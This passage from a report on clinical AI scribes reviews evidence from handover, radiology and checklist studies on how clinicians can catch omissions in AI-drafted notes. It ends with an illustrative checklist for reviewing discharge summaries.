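When hospital doctors finish a shift, they hand their patients over to the next team, and anything they leave out may be lost. The I-PASS programme gives these handovers a fixed structure. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compares nine hospitals before and after they introduced I-PASS. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harmful events fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Doctors included each of the 14 measured elements more often, nine in written handoffs and five in spoken ones. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

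The list was only one part of the programme. Junior doctors also attended a two-hour workshop and practised in role plays, senior doctors watched them and gave feedback, and the hospitals redesigned their handover documents. The researchers acknowledge they can't tell which parts mattered most. The study had no control group, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the improvement. One hospital's error rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8, and without that hospital the overall reduction would be about 17% instead of 23%.

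More complete documents did not always lead to fewer errors. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Doctors included medication lists more often, yet medication errors hardly changed, going from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions. A complete list can't prevent errors with other causes, and it only helps doctors who read it.

Many of the same researchers later took I-PASS to 32 hospitals, including 12 community hospitals. In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) report that the share of observed written handovers that usually or always included all five elements rose from 10% to 74%. The rate of harm that junior doctors blamed on poor handovers fell by 47%. These doctors knew about the programme when they answered the surveys, which may have influenced their answers.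 External mentors also coached each hospital throughout. Six authors hold equity in a company that teaches I-PASS, though they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to statisticians with no connection to the company.

A trial of a different handover structure was less encouraging. Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018), in *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, randomised 18 ward teams in Vancouver. Nine teams had a 45-minute training session, a pocket card of mnemonics, and a fixed time and place for handovers. These nine handed over more patients than the other teams (62.9 per 1,000 patient-nights, compared with 46.9), but their patients did not have fewer errors (4.8% compared with 4.1%).

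The trial included only 20 errors, so it couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The researchers also looked for errors only in patients the teams had handed over. If a team forgot to mention a patient who then deteriorated overnight, the error didn't count. This could have hidden some of the benefit, because the trained teams left fewer patients out.

I-PASS had similarly mixed results in orthopaedic surgery. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports that eight of nine handoff elements had improved 18 months after the intervention, but readmissions did not change significantly.

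These studies provide good evidence that a structured list can make handovers more complete, and weaker evidence that it prevents harm. They don't show whether a list helps people review AI drafts, because the doctors used it to prepare their own handovers. Those doctors already knew the patients and only needed reminding, whereas someone checking a summary of a chart they haven't read needs to find the information first.

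### Evidence from radiology

Radiology comes closer to this search. Some departments use structured reports, in which the radiologist fills in a field for each item instead of dictating free text. *Reporting frequency of radiology findings increases after introducing visual rating scales* describes a template for brain scans of people with memory or thinking problems. The template included an item for shrinkage of the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain important for memory. After the department introduced it, the share of reports that mentioned this region rose from 29% to 76%.

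Radiologists' true positive rate for shrinkage also rose from 10% to 55%, so the template seems to have changed what they found as well as what they wrote. But only 29% of reports covered every item on the template, up from 6%. The researchers compared 111 patients from before the change with 125 from after it, and had no control group.

In *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology*, an expert used a form to report on patients with newly diagnosed brain tumours. The structured reports were generally more thorough than the original free-text ones, and each took about eight minutes. But they omitted a second tumour, an aneurysm and a small stroke, even though the form covered tumours, blood vessels and the type of scan signal that can reveal a stroke. The free-text reports described the tumour's texture more clearly, because the form had no field for it.

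Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, ran a randomised experiment in which 40 medical students looked for abnormalities on 18 chest X-rays. Half of the students had a checklist of body regions, pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses. On X-rays with several abnormalities, the students with the checklist found 50.1% of them and the others found 41.9%. On X-rays with only one abnormality, the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance (27.5% compared with 25.0%).

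People reading scans sometimes stop searching after they find one abnormality, which may be why the checklist helped most on films with several. Similarly, a reviewer who corrects a wrong dose near the top of a draft may feel that she has done her job, and a checklist would remind her to continue. However, only three of the 18 films had a single abnormality, so the experiment was a poor test of whether the checklist helps with such films.

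Checklists may be less useful to experts. Kok and colleagues cite work by Berbaum and colleagues in which a checklist disrupted experienced radiologists' usual way of searching. Experienced doctors might similarly do worse if they had to follow someone else's order, so it may be better to let them read in their own way and use the checklist at the end.

Searching in a set order didn't help beginners either. In *Systematic viewing in radiology*, Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) trained each of 75 students in one of three ways of reading chest X-rays. Those who learned a fixed order did no better than those who learned to look wherever something caught their attention, and those who learned to cover the whole film did worse than both. In a separate experiment with normal films, radiologists looked at less of each film than students did (about 50% versus 63%) but were at least as accurate.

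These results from X-ray reading may not fully apply to charts, because a reviewer can't spot a missing recommendation with peripheral vision. Still, they are a reason not to simply tell reviewers to read everything. The radiologists probably knew which areas mattered, and a good checklist would similarly direct a reviewer to the parts of the chart that matter, such as the scan reports and the drug chart.

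Other evidence on radiology templates is mixed. An audit by Gormly, Brown and Agarwal in *Proceedings of ICIS SGCR-WIRES 2024* (2024) examined 134 cancer scan reports, 92 of them written with a template, and found no significant link between template use and errors. Because all 134 reports were already known to contain discrepancies, the audit can't show how often errors occur with or without a template.

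*Structured reporting in radiology*, a systematic review, includes a 2012 study by Hawkins and colleagues that found prepopulated reports alone did not affect error rates or dictation time. A prepopulated report resembles an AI draft in that the radiologist corrects existing text. A hospital that gave its AI scribe a template with a heading for every checklist item might therefore gain little unless reviewers also checked the text under each heading against the source. A heading such as "Follow-up" could even hide an omission if the scribe put the wrong appointment under it.

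### When to read the source, and who should read it

Hospitals can also change the order in which reviewers read, how soon they read and how many people take part. In the table, the half-minute and five-minute figures are assumptions, and the seven-minute figure comes from the simulated primary care record mentioned earlier.

| Procedure | Extra time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| List the essentials before opening the draft | About half a minute per draft | Mainly reasoning about memory |
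| Read the source before the draft | Over seven minutes for a primary care record | Indirect, from diagnosis with a checklist |
| Review each draft at once instead of in a batch | Little, but it falls between patients | Mainly reasoning about memory |
| Have a second person review the draft | About as long as the first review | Pairs did no better than individuals in a flight simulator |
| Compare a sample of signed notes with recordings | About five minutes per sampled note | Can measure omissions, but doesn't correct the other notes |

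A doctor who has just seen a patient can write down the three or four things the next reader must know before she opens the draft, so that the draft doesn't influence what she remembers. This would take about ten minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that approval rates for notes were highest when clinicians co-drafted them with AI. This is a reason to involve clinicians early, although an approved note can still be incomplete.

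A doctor who knows that a draft is waiting may put little effort into her own list, just as the mammogram readers may have put little effort into reading the films before they saw the software's marks. Listing from memory also doesn't work for a doctor who joined the ward that morning and doesn't yet know the patients.

A reviewer needs to read at least part of the source. Kok and colleagues cite a study by Sibbald and colleagues in which doctors used a checklist to verify a diagnosis of a heart or lung condition. The checklist made them more accurate only if they could re-examine the information about the patient. A checklist for drafts may likewise do little for a reviewer who uses it without opening the chart. To save time, she could open only the parts of the chart that serious omissions are likely to come from, such as scan reports, outstanding results and the drug chart, but she would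 then miss anything recorded only in a letter or a nurse's note.

Prompt review matters most for visit notes, because doctors check them mainly from memory. In the UC Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues found that doctors assessed a draft a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the assessments took place more than 21 hours afterwards. A clinic that wanted faster reviews would have to leave time between appointments.

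A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers find the same omissions difficult. Suppose half of the omissions are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 60% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, or 33% overall. Working independently, two reviewers would catch 84% of the easy ones and about 12% of the hard ones, or 48% overall. The second review doubles the time spent but still leaves most of the hard omissions in the record. These figures assume that neither reviewer is less careful because the other is also checking. A second reviewer with different knowledge, such as a pharmacist who compares the medicines with the drug chart, might help more.

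Sampled audits are a way to monitor reviewers and software, and can also show which items belong on the checklist. A small audit can be falsely reassuring, though. If one signed note in 50 has a serious omission, an audit of 50 notes has a 36% chance of finding none. With 150 notes the chance falls to 5%, but the audit would take 12.5 hours at five minutes per note.

### What guidance asks reviewers to do

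Medical Protection tells doctors to avoid omissions, and NHS England, in its letter, asks users to check what the software generated. Neither instruction includes a method for finding what is missing.

Advice in the research literature often starts from the draft too. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, recommends matching every number in an AI draft to the measured record and every finding to the images, and checking left and right, units and comparisons with earlier scans. These rules are useful, but a reviewer could follow them all and still miss a finding that the draft left out. A software prompt reproduced by Fox and colleagues has the same weakness, because it directs the model to consider "each thing in the note".

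*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns that a fluent summary may leave out an allergy, a failed treatment or a relevant negative finding. It recommends that institutions keep the original record accessible so that clinicians can verify high-risk items. Draper and colleagues suggest concentrating on the kinds of content that scribes most often omitted in their tests. A checklist for visit notes could start with these, and one for discharge summaries might start with follow-up and medicines.

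Topaz and colleagues want training programmes to teach clinicians how to audit AI-generated text, including how to recognise common error patterns, verify the AI's claims and edit systematically. The error patterns could include omissions.

### Objections to checklists

People can tick a box without looking, and the missed aneurysm shows that even an expert can fill in a form and still miss something it covers. A written answer may be harder to give without looking. A reviewer who has to enter the date of the next scan or write "none recommended" has a stronger reason to open the report. She can still guess, though, and the completed form would then make a careless review look thorough.

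Reviewers may also stop using the list. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* says the most evident limitation of I-PASS is maintaining compliance, and cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96%. The UC Davis doctors' form had only four questions, one of them about omissions, and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. The researchers asked each doctor to assess 20 drafts and sent reminders, but the median doctor assessed 11.

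A list can also draw attention away from whatever isn't on it. In the experiment with medical students, seven of the 20 who used the checklist thought it was incomplete, and some worried that it might mislead them. For example, a student who sees "rib fractures" on the list might look for fractures and overlook another problem with the ribs.

Whether a checklist helps depends on what share of serious omissions it covers. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of omissions without a list, while with one they catch 70% of the omissions it covers and none of the others. The list then has to cover more than about 43% of omissions for reviewers to catch more overall, since 0.70 × 0.43 is about 0.30. If reviewers still catch 15% of the others, it only has to cover more than about 27%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that an imperfect list can still help if its items are well chosen. Ending the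 list with an open question may also encourage reviewers to think beyond it.

The objection about time is harder to answer. Topaz and colleagues cite one study in which AI scribes saved 34 seconds per note and another in which they saved a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment. A checklist that took 80 seconds would more than cancel the first saving and use up about half of the second. Rebecca Andrews, a doctor in Connecticut, said in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that the time saved now goes into review. She warned that managers who expect greater efficiency may give clinicians more work and less time to review safely.

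A hospital could reserve longer checks for cases where an omission is likely to do the most harm. A doctor who has just treated a rash may need only a few seconds to compare the note with her memory. A discharge summary for a patient who has had three scans and several drug changes should get several minutes, even if that uses up the time the software saved. The hospital might still want the software for other reasons, but it should subtract the time spent checking from the time saved on writing.

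### A sample checklist for a discharge summary

This checklist is an untested illustration. The reviewer keeps the chart open and writes a short answer to each item, or "none", instead of ticking a box.

1. **Essentials:** Before opening the draft, what must the family doctor know about this patient?
2. **Scans and other reports:** Open each report. Is every important abnormal finding in the summary, and every recommendation in the follow-up list with a date and a person responsible?
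3. **Tests and results:** Which are still outstanding, and who will act on them? Did every test that the draft describes as done actually take place?
4. **Medicines:** Compare the drug lists from admission and discharge. Does the summary include everything the team started, stopped or changed, with the reason and any plan to stop or review it?
5. **Allergies:** Does the summary give the patient's allergy status, even if there are no known allergies?
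6. **Safety advice:** Which symptoms should make the patient seek help, and where should she go?
7. **Anything else:** What happened during this stay that isn't covered above but could change what the next doctor does?
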